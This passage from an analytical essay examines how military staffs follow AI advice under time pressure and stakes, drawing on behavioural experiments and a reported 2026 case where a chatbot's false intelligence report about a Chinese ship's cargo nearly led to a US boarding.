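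In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. People without the chatbot solved only 46 percent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points. A general whose AI aid agrees with his own first guess is in much the same position as the participants.

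In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people got a bonus for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The percentages below cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot.

| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| 30 seconds | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6 | 80.0 |
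| Bonus and feedback | 92.2 | 57.7 |

The time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers. They followed correct answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time, but the difference between the two changes could be due to chance. On these figures, time pressure doesn't make people more likely to follow a chatbot they have chosen to consult.

The time limit did not make the chatbot's errors more damaging either. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it at least twice solved 20 percent of the puzzles without the limit and 12 percent with it. But people working without the chatbot also did worse under the limit, solving 33 percent instead of 47. The chatbot's errors therefore lowered its frequent users' accuracy by about 27 points without the limit and about 21 with it. Shaw and Nave found no evidence that the limit changed the gap in accuracy between puzzles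 the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

Haste makes a fallible aid more attractive, because people are less likely to find the answer alone. Under the time limit, frequent users solved 71 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, more than twice the share that people solved without it. If those rates held for any mix of right and wrong answers, people under the time limit would solve more puzzles with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 35 percent of the time. Without the limit, it would have to be right about 44 percent of the time. These thresholds are rough, because the frequent users chose to use the chatbot often, and they don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Still, they suggest why a hurried staff might sensibly use an aid that a staff with more time should ignore.

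People in these experiments seem not to have known when the chatbot was wrong. Those who had it were more confident in their answers than those who didn't (77 percent against 65), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, they were about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Defense One describes the experiments as showing that people rely on an AI's judgement "even when they know it's wrong", but these results suggest the opposite. That is more worrying for a commander, because an officer who knows that the aid is wrong can at least be ordered to speak up.

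Every answer in these experiments came with a rationale, so they can't show whether people would have followed the answers less without one. They do show how people under time pressure treat short, confident explanations, and a busy staff is likely to use a language model under similar conditions.

### When mistakes cost more

Commanders answer for their mistakes in a way that people recruited online don't, which might make them check more carefully. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a bonus and quick feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent, and people also followed right answers slightly more often. But everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, so it is unclear whether stakes alone would help commanders, who don't get quick feedback.

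*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) raised the stakes for participants and gave them no feedback once two practice rounds were over. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. A third saw only the verdict, a third also saw highlighted words, and a third saw the verdict with reasons written by ChatGPT. A separate program produced the verdicts, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify each one. ChatGPT could have justified the opposite verdict too, so its reasons had nothing to do with how the program had decided.

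Everyone earned a 50-cent bonus for each right answer. In some rounds they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in others they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The researchers measured how often people corrected their own mistakes by taking the AI's correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Without added pressure, people who read ChatGPT's reasons did better on both measures than people who saw only the verdict. This conflicts with most of the experiments in the previous section and gives some support to the case for written rationales. The type of explanation was a statistically significant predictor only of how often people kept their right answers, the measure that matters for catching errors. One reason for the difference may be that everyone had to judge the review before seeing the AI's verdict. Another may be that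 the reasons could be generic, such as that a review praised a hotel without mentioning any drawbacks, and a reader who had just judged the review could see that this proved little.

Pressure cancelled the improvement. When mistakes cost money, people who read ChatGPT's reasons kept their right answers about 8 percent less often, and people who saw only the verdict about 6 percent less often. Both groups spent 40 percent longer on their first judgement and 10 percent longer considering the advice, so they weren't being careless. The time limit did more harm, although people used only 20 of their 30 seconds on average. One said, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision." Because participants had time to spare, Haduong and Smith suggest slowing people down in this situation. A commander could do the same by refusing to hear a recommendation until the staff has used the available time.

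Higher stakes therefore helped with the puzzles but not with the hotel reviews. Feedback may explain some of this, and so may how hard the answers are to check. A person who takes more care can work out the price of the ball and see that 10 cents is wrong, but more care does little for a hotel review, because people working alone can spot a fake only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. If ease of checking is the reason, a commander's sense of responsibility should help most with claims that someone can look up, such as when a report was filed, and least with predictions about the enemy.

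Responsibility could even make commanders worse at using AI advice. Haduong and Smith cite a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of being responsible had this effect on business managers. However, the survey relied on managers' descriptions of what they would do and didn't observe their behavior.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when a staff passes on a chatbot's error. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources who said the military had moved to intercept the ship. According to Israel National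 News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the wrong conclusion. Israel National News reports that the analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated among military officials. CNN quoted descriptions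 of the report as "entirely false" and as having "almost started a war".

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing to board, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations headquarters did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The public account therefore depends on CNN's sources, and the dozens of retellings add no further confirmation.

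If the account is right, the second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Even if it added no false claim, it removed the signs of where the original claim had come from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* calls it the kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. An analyst's hasty note saying "the chatbot thinks these are centrifuge parts" would probably have prompted a phone call to check the claim within minutes. Months before the story broke, Dehghani told Defense One that language models remove signals about who wrote something.

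The standard report formats in doctrine help readers find the judgement, the sources and the date quickly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources. But readers came to trust these formats when a trained person had to do the work of filling them in, and a language model can now fill them in without doing that work. Outlook India reports that several officials told CNN there is no single set of standards for verifying what AI systems produce. A simple rule would require reports to name any AI system that contributed a claim, next to that claim. The analyst would have to add only a line of text, and the reader would have a reason to check the claim.

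Officials caught the error by looking at the underlying intelligence, as people who hold the third view would expect. They could do so because the claim concerned a particular ship's cargo and there was an earlier source to compare it with. They could not have checked a prediction that China would send such a ship next month in the same way. The check came late, though, and it isn't known what prompted it. The officials may have had a routine review before any boarding, or someone may have had second thoughts about boarding a Chinese ship. The difference matters because a staff can rely on a routine review but can't count on someone having doubts in time.

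The case also can't be assumed to be typical. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays one source's claim that similar errors have appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. But journalists hear about dramatic errors that someone caught. They are unlikely to hear about errors that an analyst quickly corrected, or about errors that nobody caught and that may still be on file as fact.

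Nobody saw the same error as a bare number, so it's unclear from this case whether the written report made it harder to catch. An officer who saw "nuclear-related cargo: 0.91" on a screen might have immediately asked what the figure was based on. The aircraft might equally have been launched sooner, just as crews fired because of the icon on the Patriot screen. It's also unclear whether the error was specific to AI, because a tired analyst could have misread the manifest and written the same report unaided. The chatbot clearly let one analyst produce a finished document quickly, and some officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work even faster.

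### Several readers, one check

Having several readers helps, as it did with the false claim about the quarry, only if they actually check. Suppose three officers read a report, and each would catch half of the mistakes alone. Together they would catch about 88 percent. If each assumes that the others have checked and catches only 15 percent, together they catch about 39 percent, which is less than one officer who feels responsible would catch alone. These numbers are invented, but in the ship case the report evidently went through several people before anyone opened the source.

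A commander can reduce the danger by making one named officer responsible for a specific check, such as opening the original manifest, but that officer needs the training and time to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Experiments that compare a lone participant with an ideal staff would therefore make many real staffs look better than they are.

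War adds to the staff's workload. A former senior military official told Defense One that about two weeks into a conflict, a force works through its prepared list of targets and starts demanding new ones. Staff must then divide their time between checking targets and producing them, and the targets they produce are much easier to count than the errors they stop. The official also thought that, because of the rush to deploy AI tools, there might be no measures in place to keep users' judgement sharp or to monitor how the tools affect it.

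Staffs also lack a tested failure rate for AI aids, though they have one for most equipment. An official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. Without a failure rate for the specific task, an officer can't judge how much checking is enough, whether the aid gives a paragraph or a score.

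None of the experiments described so far gave serving officers right and wrong advice from a language model, with and without the model's reasons. Armed forces could run such an experiment with little new setup, because they already hold command-post exercises, in which staffs work through an invented war. The organisers could plant a false claim about a ship's cargo and present it as a bare score, a standard report, or a report that names the chatbot, with a link to the manifest in every case. They could then record how long the staff took to open the manifest and what the commander had ordered by then. Including true claims in the same formats would show whether a format made staffs better at spotting errors or only slower to act. The main difficulty is finding enough staffs, because a staff of 50 people counts as one result, and a convincing comparison might need dozens of staffs for each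 format.
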